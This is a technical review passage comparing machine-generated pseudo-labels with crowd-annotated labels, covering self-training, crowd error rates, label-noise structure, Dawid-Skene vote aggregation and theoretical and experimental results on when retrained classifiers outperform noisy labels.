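# Pseudo-labels versus human-annotated labels: when machine-generated training labels are more reliable than crowd labels

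## What are pseudo-labels, and what does it mean for a label to be reliable?

A pseudo-label is a training label that a model, instead of a person, assigns to an example, and that is used in later training as if it had come with the data. Researchers first used pseudo-labels when they had a few human labels and a lot of unlabelled data. Pseudo-labels have given better results than human labels in some experiments and worse results in others. For example, *Pseudo Label Is Better Than Human Label* (Hwang, Sim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same speech recogniser had a lower error rate when trained on machine transcripts than when trained on human ones.

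In supervised training, a network takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs a probability for each possible class. A loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average loss over many examples. The algorithm doesn't check whether a label is correct, so wrong labels affect the parameters just as right ones do. After training, researchers test the network on examples it has not seen by comparing its predictions with carefully made labels, called gold labels.

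### How people make labels

Many human labels come from online workers who follow written instructions. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked such workers to identify German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts that expressed hostility to immigrants. In a first pilot, they asked a single overall question, and the workers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance. The researchers then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. They counted a comment as hostile only if both answers were yes.

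They recruited eight German speakers through the platform Prolific and kept six after a 50-comment qualification test. All six labelled those 50 comments and another 200, three workers labelled each of a further 950, and one worker labelled each of the remaining 3,800. The majority votes on the first 1,200 comments became the gold labels for testing. The 3,800 comments with single votes became the training set, which cost about 8 cents a label. A crowd label comes from paid workers without special training in the subject, and sometimes from only one of them, as in this training set. An expert label comes from someone trained in the subject or the labelling rules. Here an expert relabelled 120 of the gold comments without seeing the crowd's answers, and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them.

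### How models make labels

The standard recipe is self-training, in which a model learns from labels that it, or a teacher trained on a smaller labelled set, has predicted. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, lay it out as a loop, which in teacher-and-student terms runs as follows:

1. Train a model, the teacher, on the examples that people have labelled.
2. Run the teacher on unlabelled examples and record its confidence in each class.
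3. Keep the predictions that clear a confidence threshold and set the other examples aside.
4. Train a new model, the student, on the human labels and the surviving pseudo-labels together.
5. Make the student the next teacher and repeat, until no unlabelled examples remain or none clears the threshold.

In step 4 the student $h$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(h(x),y)+\frac{\gamma}{|X|}\sum_{(x,\tilde y)\in X}\ell(h(x),\tilde y)+\lambda\|h\|^2.$$

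The first term is the average loss over the $m$ human-labelled examples in $S$, and the second is the average loss over the pseudo-labelled examples in $X$. The last term penalises needlessly complicated models. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the pseudo-labels count.

The threshold is hard to choose because a low one lets in more wrong labels, while a high one relies entirely on the teacher's confidence score, which can be inaccurate when the teacher has seen few labelled examples. Dropping the selection doesn't help either. Amini and colleagues point out that a model that labels every example in the first round and retrains on the result ends up performing like the model it started from. Wrong labels that pass the threshold join the next training set, where the model can become more confident in them, an effect called confirmation bias.

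A pseudo-label can be hard or soft. If the teacher gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the hard label is the first class, while the soft label keeps all three numbers. In *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) find that hard labels dominate in self-training. They are much less popular in distillation, where a small student model learns to reproduce a larger teacher's outputs. In a method called Noisy Student, however, the student is often larger than its teacher, and it trains on deliberately distorted inputs.

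Pseudo-labelling is older than deep learning. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed pattern using its own output in place of a teacher's answers. It never converges to the optimal detector, but in any practical case it performs almost as well. Yarowsky, in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995), trained a classifier on its own labels for words with two meanings. For "plant", two seed words ("life" and "manufacturing") labelled 188 of 7,538 occurrences, and the algorithm spread labels from there. Over twelve words it averaged 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for a classifier trained on hand-tagged examples, though it also used the tendency of a word to keep one meaning within a document, which the hand-trained classifier did not. Without this, its best average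 was 95.5%. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied the method to a deep network, which recomputed its hard labels at every update and gave them no weight at first, then more as training went on. With 600 labelled images of handwritten digits, error fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. In March 2026 Kage and colleagues called pseudo-labelling "at once deceptively simple and remarkably influential", and they extend the term to distillation and much of self-supervised learning, where a model trains on targets computed from unlabelled data. They also report that researchers mostly test these methods by hiding labels from tidy, balanced datasets, which real unlabelled data seldom resemble.

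### Where the teacher's knowledge comes from

"Pseudo-labels beat human labels" is a different claim for different teachers.

The claim is most surprising, and most needs explaining, when the teacher learned only from the human labels that its own labels are compared with. The teacher then has no other source of information about which class is which, so if its labels are better, training must have removed some of the error in the human labels.

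A teacher can also have an advantage over its student because it is larger and trained on extra data. Hwang and colleagues used a teacher with 600 million parameters to label speech for a student with 155 million. The teacher had trained on 575,000 hours of labelled speech and 1.15 million hours of unlabelled speech. It processed each recording in both directions, whereas the student had to transcribe the words as they came in. If such a teacher's transcripts prove better than people's, that result comes from a strong system trained with a very large stock of labels, so it doesn't show that the labels were unnecessary. Hwang and colleagues write that a good initial teacher still needs them.

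The third option is to prompt a general model with the labelling rules. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?*, gave the language model GPT-3 between one and eight labelled examples, followed by the item to label. Hakimi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same two questions as their workers, with the workers' guidelines as the prompt. In this comparison, the model and the workers follow the same instructions, and the model's knowledge comes almost entirely from its earlier training on other text. That training may have included the test data. Hakimi and colleagues collected fresh comments partly to reduce this risk.

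### Accuracy, consistency and usefulness

People call labels "reliable" in at least three senses. Accuracy is the share of labels that match the gold labels. Consistency is the degree to which similar examples, or repeated labellings of one example, get the same label, whether or not it is correct. Usefulness for training is how well a student model trained on the labels scores against gold labels.

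An invented example shows how the first two differ. Two people, Ann and Ben, each label four photographs of birds twice. Ann has learned the names the wrong way round, while Ben knows the birds but is careless.

| Photograph | Gold label | Ann, first pass | Ann, second pass | Ben, first pass | Ben, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crow | raven | raven | crow | crow |
| 2 | crow | raven | raven | raven | crow |
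| 3 | raven | crow | crow | raven | raven |
| 4 | raven | crow | crow | raven | crow |

Ann repeats her label on all four photographs, but every label is wrong. Ben repeats his on only two, but he labels three of the four correctly in each pass. A student model that learned Ann's rule perfectly would get every bird wrong. If it were trained instead on a few thousand labels of Ben's quality, it might well be more accurate than Ben.

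Ben's slips are random errors, which are independent from one example to the next. Ann's are systematic errors, which recur on the same kind of example. Majority voting reduces only random error. If three workers each mislabel 20% of items, independently, their majority is wrong on $3(0.2)^2(0.8)+(0.2)^3=10.4\%$. If all three make the same mistakes as Ann, their majority is wrong as often as she is. Statisticians have long tried to separate the two kinds of error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traces the effort to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that estimates the true labels and each worker's reliability together.

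A trained classifier run twice on the same photograph ordinarily returns the same answer, so this kind of consistency is no evidence that the answer is correct. Hwang and colleagues conclude that their pseudo-labels are more consistent than human labels, but their evidence is the student models' error rates, which measure the labels' usefulness. Greater consistency is a plausible explanation for those error rates, but it would need to be tested separately.

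### How researchers score labels and models

The usual measure for speech is word error rate. To calculate it, we align the transcript with the correct one, count the words substituted, deleted and inserted, and divide the total by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone said "turn off the kitchen light" and the transcript reads "turn of the kitchen lights", the rate is $(2+0+0)/5=40\%$. Papers often quote relative changes, so a fall from 10% to 8% counts as a 20% reduction.

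Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. About 21.7% of the gold comments in Hakimi and colleagues' study were hostile, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 78.3% of the time. F1 avoids this problem by combining precision ($P$), the share of flagged comments that are hostile, with recall ($R$), the share of hostile comments that are flagged. The formula is $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$. If 10 comments are hostile and a classifier flags 12, 8 of them correctly, then $P=8/12$ and $R=8/10$, so $F_1=16/22\approx0.73$. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class.

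Agreement between labellers also needs a correction for chance, because two people who both answer "not hostile" nearly every time will agree often even if they don't read the comments. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is $\kappa=(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random at their usual rates. If two labellers each mark 10% of comments as hostile and agree on 90% of comments, the agreement expected by chance is $0.1^2+0.9^2=0.82$, so $\kappa=(0.90-0.82)/(1-0.82)\approx0.44$. Passonneau (1997), in *Applying Reliability Metrics to Co-Reference Annotation*, preferred kappa for this reason, having found that precision and recall could look misleadingly high on the same data. The expert's 88.3% agreement with Hakimi and colleagues' crowd corresponds to a kappa of 0.73.

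Krippendorff's alpha is $\alpha=1-D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the same two labellers and a large sample, it gives $1-0.10/0.18\approx0.44$ again. Its advantage is that it handles any number of labellers and missing votes. Hakimi and colleagues report 0.49 on their 200-comment pilot and 0.43 on the 950 comments with three votes, which means the workers disagreed about half as often as expected by chance. Both coefficients measure only consistency between labellers, so two labellers who both gave Ann's labels would score 1 whether or not those labels were correct.

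### Four ways to compare the sources

The cleanest way to compare human labels with pseudo-labels is to put both on the same items and train the same student model in the same way on each set. Only the source of the labels then differs, so a difference in the students' scores reflects the labels. Hwang and colleagues' speech experiment attempts this comparison. A confidence threshold can undermine it by removing the hardest examples from the pseudo-labeled set while the human-labeled set keeps them.

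Two sets of labels can be the same size without covering the same items. Part of Hakimi and colleagues' study used active learning, in which the classifier picks which comments to have labelled next. The human-label and machine-label versions each ended with 530 labels, but because the picks depended on earlier labels, the two sets could cover different comments. The score then reflects both the quality of the labels and the choice of comments.

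Someone with a budget would more likely compare labels at equal cost. Wang and colleagues set budgets at the price of 10 human labels, then 20, and so on up to 5,120. At their prices, $1.10 bought 10 human labels for a sentiment task or nearly 480 from GPT-3. To simulate human labeling, they used the datasets' existing labels and charged the crowd price for each. They note that some datasets use experts or several votes per item, so this pricing probably favors the human labels.

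Finally, researchers can compare the sources using all the data each can label. Hakimi and colleagues compared 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) with 3,800 human labels ($316). This is a realistic comparison for a small laboratory, but the machine labels could win through volume alone, even if each label were somewhat worse. Which source wins can depend on the comparison chosen. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3's labels trained the better model on small budgets, while human labels did on large ones.

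## How often are crowd labels wrong, and in what ways?

Whether a model's labels are more reliable than a crowd's depends partly on the crowd's error rate, and published rates range from a fraction of a percent to about 40%. Some of this range comes from the difficulty of the task and some from how carefully people checked the work, so there is no single human error rate to compare a model against.

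### Measured error rates

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a classifier for each dataset to flag likely errors. They flagged an example if a classifier that had not trained on it gave the existing label a much lower probability than some other class. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets. Each worker could choose the existing label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five supported the existing label, the researchers counted it as an error.

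| Test set | Content | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | tiny photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | tiny photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 10.12% |

The average over all ten was 3.3%. These figures are minimums, because nobody checked the labels that the classifier accepted, and a classifier will accept a wrong label if it has learned the same mistake from its training data. Fuller checks find more errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) estimates an error rate of 11.1% for ImageNet, using a later project in which people re-annotated every image, and 0.8% for CIFAR-10, using about 50 votes per image.

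Dataset builders had already filtered many of these labels, and some came from automatic procedures, so the audit doesn't measure how often individual workers are wrong. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid three Mechanical Turk workers to relabel each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, then compared the answers with the official labels. The three sets of labels, each with one worker's answer per image, had error rates of 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6%. The majority vote was wrong on 9.03% of images. For CIFAR-100, they bought one label per image. Workers chose one of 20 broad groups and then a class within it, and got the group wrong 25.6% of the time and the class wrong 40.2%.

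A single vote was wrong 18% of the time on CIFAR-10, although the majority of 50 voters disagrees with the official label on fewer than 1% of the test images. The pay scheme probably explains part of the single-vote error rate. Workers earned 3 cents for ten images, plus a large bonus if they did more batches than average. The researchers never rejected work for being inaccurate and blocked only people whose answers followed a fixed pattern. The 18% is therefore a fair estimate for low-paid, unchecked crowd work, but a better-run project should have a lower error rate. The CIFAR-100 figure is also somewhat too high, because some images contain two of the classes. For example, when a man holds up a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to answer "man".

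Screening can be expensive too. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers asked people whether the word "they" referred to one person or several, and had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowd workers. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students. The students were right 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English, though the pilot was too small for that difference to be statistically significant. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar weakness among 165 American crowd workers, who agreed with the study's human coders less often than language models did, though this measures consistency rather than who was right.

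In object detection, where people draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, missing boxes are a bigger problem than wrong names. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had crowds re-annotate four standard datasets. On one of them, COCO, they found 16,219 objects without a box, equal to 44% of the original number of boxes, and only 254 with the wrong class. Many of the missing objects were tiny or doubtful, but leaving out uncertain cases and objects under 40 pixels tall still left 2,685 missing boxes and 98 wrong classes. Experts who reviewed a sample of COCO images judged that the new annotations missed 6.1% of visible objects, compared with 13.1% for the originals.

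### Why people choose the wrong label

Some errors are slips, where the worker would often answer correctly on a second try. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers with experience of labelling projects. The researchers mostly blamed slips on fatigue and shortcuts, such as judging a text's sentiment from a few keywords.

Unclear instructions cause a different kind of error, because workers have to invent a rule and may then apply it consistently. In Hakimi and colleagues' first pilot, for example, a single broad question about hostility produced almost no agreement. Developers interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) described the same problem in systems that interpret sensor data. One said it was unclear at first how to annotate scenes with poor visibility. The study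 concludes that vague or changing guidelines put systematic errors into the data.

Workers may also lack the knowledge the task needs. Wei and colleagues expected workers to have this problem with some of the animals and plants in CIFAR-100, so they gave them an example picture of every class. Workers still gave pictures of shrews one particular wrong label more often than the right one.

Finally, an example may have no single right answer. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that Northcutt and colleagues' workers rejected, 597 were for pictures in which the majority saw both the labelled class and the suggested one. Of the 725 film review labels they rejected, there were 552 where no answer won a majority. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed and sorted their disagreements. They had originally given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending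 on the question. After they corrected slips and counted answers they accepted as equally valid, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different readings of the comment, which can be worth recording.

The remedy for wrong labels depends on their cause. Harvey and colleagues suggest retraining or filtering out workers who don't follow the instructions, but rewriting the instructions when those are the problem. Asking the same person the same question twice would help distinguish accidental mistakes from settled opinions, but researchers almost never report doing this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that did, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

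### Human errors cluster, and that makes them harder to train on

Researchers who develop training methods for unreliable labels often create the errors themselves, by taking a clean dataset and changing labels at random. We can describe any pattern of errors by the probability that an example $x$ of true class $i$ receives the label $j$:

$$T_{ij}(x)=P(\text{label}=j\mid \text{true class}=i,\ x).$$

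In the simplest kind of artificial label noise, every wrong class is equally likely. A more realistic kind makes some confusions more likely than others, such as truck with automobile, but still uses the same probabilities for every truck, so a clear photograph is as likely to be mislabeled as a blurred one.

Crowd workers tend to confuse particular classes. In Wei and colleagues' data, about 20% of the snake and worm pictures were labelled as the other animal, and most CIFAR-100 classes had fewer than four common wrong labels. Workers also used some labels more than others. Each class had 500 pictures, but they used "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. The errors also depended on the individual picture. When the researchers sorted the pictures in each CIFAR-10 class into five groups of similar-looking images, the error patterns differed between groups far more than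 they would have if the class alone determined the errors.

They then trained the same network on the human labels and on artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between classes. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 with ordinary training.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Test accuracy with human errors | Test accuracy with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
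| One worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any of the three gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With the official labels, the network reached 92.9%. So artificial errors in 17% of the labels lowered its result by about 2 percentage points, while human errors in 17% lowered it by about 8. Human errors in only 9% of the labels lowered it nearly as much as artificial errors in 40%.

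Wei and colleagues explain this by memorisation. A network usually fits the correct labels first and the wrong ones later, since errors with no pattern have to be learned one picture at a time. But human errors fall on misleading pictures that resemble one another, so the network can learn them as if they were a rule. In their experiments, the network became confident in wrong human labels more easily than in wrong artificial ones.

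On CIFAR-100, however, the gap between human and artificial errors was only 1.2 points. The gap also almost disappeared with DivideMix, a method that trains two networks, sets aside labels that look wrong and treats those pictures as unlabelled. Trained on one worker's labels, DivideMix reached about 95.2% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as with the official labels (95.4%). Clustered errors do a lot of harm to a network trained as if every label were correct, but a method such as DivideMix can undo much of that harm.

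The clustering of label errors also affects tests. People often build hard benchmarks by keeping the examples that current models get wrong, but a correct prediction also counts as wrong when the label is wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the later annotation, 61% had a wrong label. In ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark built this way, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers.

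### Combining several workers' votes

The usual defence against individual mistakes is to ask several people and take the majority answer. If each worker is independently right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, the majority of three workers is right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of five is right 94.2%. Accuracy approaches 100% as the number of workers grows.

Now suppose that 10% of the items are so misleading that every worker gets them wrong, and that workers make independent mistakes on the rest. If each worker labels 88.9% of the ordinary items correctly, each is still right 80% of the time overall, so individual accuracy is unchanged. But a majority vote of three workers is now right only 86.9% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 89.0% of the time, and adding more workers cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

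CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues' ten-class set, shows how far real workers' errors are from independent. If the three workers' errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the majority vote would have been wrong on about 6% of images (counting a random pick when all three differed). It was wrong on 9%. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images and were all right on 59.79%, so they agreed on a wrong answer for the remaining 0.48%, about 240 images. With independent errors, we would expect three or four such images.

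A majority vote also counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene's method of 1979 tries to fix this by estimating each worker's habits along with the true labels. They devised it to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Each worker $m$ gets a confusion table, whose entry $\pi^{(m)}_{ck}$ is the probability that this worker answers $k$ when the true class is $c$. The method goes as follows:

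1. For each item $j$, set the probability $q_j(c)$ of each class $c$ to its share of the votes. If two of three workers answered "crow", the probability of "crow" starts at 2/3.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and fill in each worker's table. Among the items that worker $m$ labelled,
$$\pi^{(m)}_{ck}=\frac{\text{sum of } q_j(c) \text{ over items that } m \text{ labelled } k}{\text{sum of } q_j(c) \text{ over all items that } m \text{ labelled}}.$$
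Also estimate how common each class is, $p_c$, as the average of $q_j(c)$ over all items.
3. Treat the tables as correct and recompute the labels. If worker $m$ gave item $j$ the label $z_{mj}$, then $q_j(c)$ is proportional to $p_c\prod_m \pi^{(m)}_{c,z_{mj}}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, then give each item its most probable class.

Step 3 can overrule a majority. Suppose 20% of comments are hostile. One worker flags 90% of hostile comments and 5% of non-hostile ones, while two less attentive workers each flag 40% of hostile comments and 10% of non-hostile ones. If only the first worker flags a comment, the majority label is "not hostile". The method compares $0.2\times0.9\times0.6\times0.6=0.0648$ for "hostile" with $0.8\times0.05\times0.9\times0.9=0.0324$ for "not hostile", so it gives the comment a two-thirds probability of being hostile.

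The method can even use answers from a worker like Ann, who swaps crows and ravens, as long as most of the others can tell the birds apart. Her table will show the swap, so her "raven" becomes evidence for a crow. But if most workers share her mistake, the method will treat their answers as correct and the few workers who know better as unreliable. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that the model assumes workers' errors are independent once we know the true class, and that nothing else about the item affects them. The CIFAR-10N results contradict both assumptions.

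The tables also need a lot of data. With 100 classes, each worker's table has 9,900 free entries, and many workers label only a few dozen items. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) treats the resulting overfitting as the method's main drawback and proposes simpler versions, one of which uses a single table for all workers. Another simplification, the "one-coin" model described in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), gives each worker a single probability of being right. None of these models helps when each item has only one vote, as was true of most of Hakimi and colleagues' training comments.

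### When crowd workers use language models

Northcutt's and Wei's teams collected their labels before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so people made the mistakes in them. This is less certain for newer crowd labels. For their paper *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a detector on older summaries by people and new ones by ChatGPT, and checked its results against records of what workers had typed and pasted. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. The sample was only 46 summaries, so the 95% intervals for the low and high estimates are wide, together running from 20% to 61%.

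*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on Prolific, estimated the rate of language model use at about 30%. Asking workers directly not to use a model and showing them the text as an image together cut the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. The machine-assisted summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms but were much more similar to each other.

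More recent evidence relies mostly on what people report. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), and 44 of the 100 who had crowdsourced written answers said they had seen workers use language models. Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific participants admitted to using language models for some survey work. Nobody can now repeat the original study on the original platform, because Amazon set 30 September 2026 as the date for Mechanical Turk's permanent closure (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026).

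These figures all come from writing tasks, so they can't be applied directly to labelling. Clicking "hostile" takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers have less to gain from using a model, but their use of one is also harder to detect because a click has no style to examine. A trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), with about 3,000 planned participants, includes data labelling among its tasks and should give a better estimate for labelling.

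If a crowd worker pastes an item into a language model and submits its answer, the result is a pseudo-label paid for as a crowd label. If many workers do this, an experiment that compares human with machine labels is partly comparing machine labels with each other, and will tend to underestimate the difference between the two kinds. Voting also becomes less reliable, because workers who copy from the same model share its mistakes. They agree with one another so often that Dawid and Skene's method may rate them as the most reliable workers in the crowd.

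Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to detect crowd workers who copy a language model's answers, without knowing the right answers. The researcher labels the items with a language model and groups those that got the same label. Within a group, two people who read the items should agree more often about the same item than about two different ones, because they respond to details that the model's label leaves out. Two copiers will agree equally often in both cases, so their score, the difference between the two rates, is close to zero. The check works best if the researcher uses the same model as the workers. It can catch people who copy or guess on some or all of their items, but it is not guaranteed to catch someone who reads each item and then decides how to combine their own answer with the model's.

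## How can a model's labels be more accurate than the labels it was trained on?

A model can label more accurately than the people it learned from if their mistakes are mostly random. It tends to give similar examples similar answers, so each answer depends on many labels, and the random mistakes in those labels largely cancel out. Majority voting cancels mistakes by combining several labels for each example. A model can do the same with one label per example if the dataset contains enough similar examples.

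### Averaging over similar examples

Suppose a dataset contains 25 almost identical photographs of a crow. A worker labels each one "crow" or "raven" and has an independent 20% chance of getting it wrong, so about five of the labels will be wrong. We then train a model that is too simple to tell the photographs apart. It has to give all 25 the same label, and it fits the data best by choosing the most common one. That label is wrong only if the worker made at least 13 mistakes, which has probability

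$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{25-k}\approx 0.0004.$$

The error rate has fallen from 20% to about 0.04%, although nobody gave the model any new information about crows.

This gain disappears when the errors are systematic. For example, a dataset might have many such groups of 25, of which workers label four in five perfectly. In the remaining groups, the crows sit in a pose that makes every worker mistake them for ravens. The labels are still wrong 20% of the time, but now the model is too, because it learns "raven" for the misleading groups. If the errors are a mixture of random and systematic, averaging removes only the random part, just as majority voting does.

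Averaging can even increase the error rate. If a pose misleads workers 60% of the time, the majority of 25 labels is wrong about 85% of the time. In all of these cases the model gives each group a single label, so its labels are consistent, but its error rate on a given group can be anywhere from 0.04% to 100%.

A real network can distinguish very similar photographs, so it averages their labels only partly. In *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, Jeong and Chung (2024) analyse this partial averaging in self-distillation, where a student trains on the soft labels of a teacher with the same architecture. They consider a classifier with fixed features and a trainable final layer, and assume that examples of the same class have more similar features than examples of different classes. Each round of self-distillation works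 roughly like averaging every example's label with the labels of examples that have similar features. A few rounds make the groups that correspond to the classes clearer, but too many start to blend the classes together.

### When a classifier beats its labels

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, work out how much data this takes in a simple case with two classes. An example $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and its true label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The examples follow

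$$x=y(1+u)\mu+\text{random variation in the other directions},$$

where $u$ is a positive random number. The vector $\mu$ points from the boundary towards the positive class, and its length $\gamma$ is the smallest possible distance between an example and the boundary, so a larger $\gamma$ means better separated classes. Each given label $\hat y$ is wrong with probability $p<1/2$, independently of the others and of the example.

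The classifier is an average of the $n$ training examples, with each one multiplied by its given label:

$$\hat\theta_0=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat y_i x_i.$$

It labels a new example $x$ by the sign of $\langle x,\hat\theta_0\rangle=\frac1n\sum_i\hat y_i\langle x_i,x\rangle$. This is a weighted vote of all the given labels, with more weight on examples more closely aligned with $x$. The mechanism is the same as in the crow example, except that the groups now overlap.

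A correct label moves the average towards $\mu$ and a wrong one moves it away, so if a fraction $p$ of the labels are wrong, the remaining signal is proportional to $1-2p$. The signal is 60% as strong as with clean labels when 20% of labels are wrong, and 20% as strong when 40% are wrong. Random variation in the other directions increasingly cancels out as we average over more examples.

Das and colleagues prove that the classifier is right more often than the labels it learned from if

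$$n\ge 8\lambda^2\,\frac{\log(1/p)}{(1-2p)^2}\,\frac{d}{\gamma^4},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how widely the examples spread in the other directions. (The result also needs $p$ to be above a threshold that is tiny when $d$ and $n$ are large, since it's hard to beat labels that are almost perfect.) The number of examples needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of features. Raising the share of wrong labels from 20% to 40% multiplies it by about five, even though labels that are 60% right are easier to beat than labels that are 80% right. Doubling the separation divides it by 16. They also show that no other method could improve much on how this number depends on $d$ and $p$.

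Next comes the step that makes these predictions pseudo-labels. In full retraining, the classifier labels its own training examples, giving $\tilde y_i$, and we throw away the given labels and compute a new average, $\hat\theta_1=\frac1n\sum_i\tilde y_i x_i$. For a fixed separation and spread, and ignoring constant factors, the second classifier beats the first if $p$ is close enough to 1/2 and

$$N\log N\;\lesssim\;n\;\lesssim\;dN,\qquad\text{where }N=\frac{d}{(1-2p)^2}.$$

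Below this range, the first classifier has seen too little data to produce better labels than the given ones. The upper end may only reflect the method of proof, as Das and colleagues say, and it is far above the number of parameters.

Retraining helps more when more labels are wrong. The bounds on both classifiers' errors shrink exponentially as data is added, but at different rates. If $p$ is the fraction of wrong labels, the rate depends on $(1-2p)^2$ for the first classifier and on roughly $1-2p$ for the second. When 45% of labels are wrong, these values are 0.01 and 0.1, so the second classifier's bound shrinks faster. When few labels are wrong, both values are close to 1, so retraining helps little.

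A simulation in the same paper shows how class separation affects retraining. It used 300 training examples with 50 features each, and 40% of the labels were wrong. With well-separated classes ($\gamma^2=0.5$), the first classifier was right on 89% of new examples and the retrained one on 97.7%. With $\gamma^2=0.3$, both scored 68%. In the well-separated case, many mislabelled examples were far from the boundary, where the classifier could correct them. The classifier's own mistakes occur mostly near the boundary, so training replaces many scattered errors with fewer errors concentrated on difficult examples.

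Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, studied classes that overlap, so even the best classifier makes some mistakes. Their calculations rely on a method from statistical physics that isn't yet fully rigorous. They found the largest gains for medium-sized datasets, because a teacher with little data can't correct many labels and one with a lot of data is already good. When no labels were wrong, the student could benefit only from the extra information in soft labels, and a round of self-distillation improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Hard labels were nearly as good as soft ones in most of the noisy settings, so the gain comes mainly from removing label errors. On photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of labels flipped, one round improved accuracy by about 5 points with a medium amount of data and by almost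 nothing with a lot.

### What happened with real images

Das and colleagues tested retraining on labels that a privacy method had randomised. Such methods change some labels at random so that nobody can be sure of any one person's true answer, and stronger privacy means more wrong labels. The researchers trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, from scratch on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Its only information about the classes came from the noisy labels and from 5,000 correctly labelled images, which the researchers used to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

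A second kind of retraining keeps only the images whose predicted label matches the given one. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset and noise | Given labels correct | Predicted labels correct | Test accuracy of first network | After full retraining | After retraining on agreed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strong | 32.6% | 59.3% | 57.8% | 60.1% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 57.1% | 81.6% | 79.1% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
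| CIFAR-10, weak | 76.7% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100, strong | 22.4% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 46.3% | 50.9% | 44.5% | 47.0% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100, weak | 68.1% | 66.5% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 59.5% |

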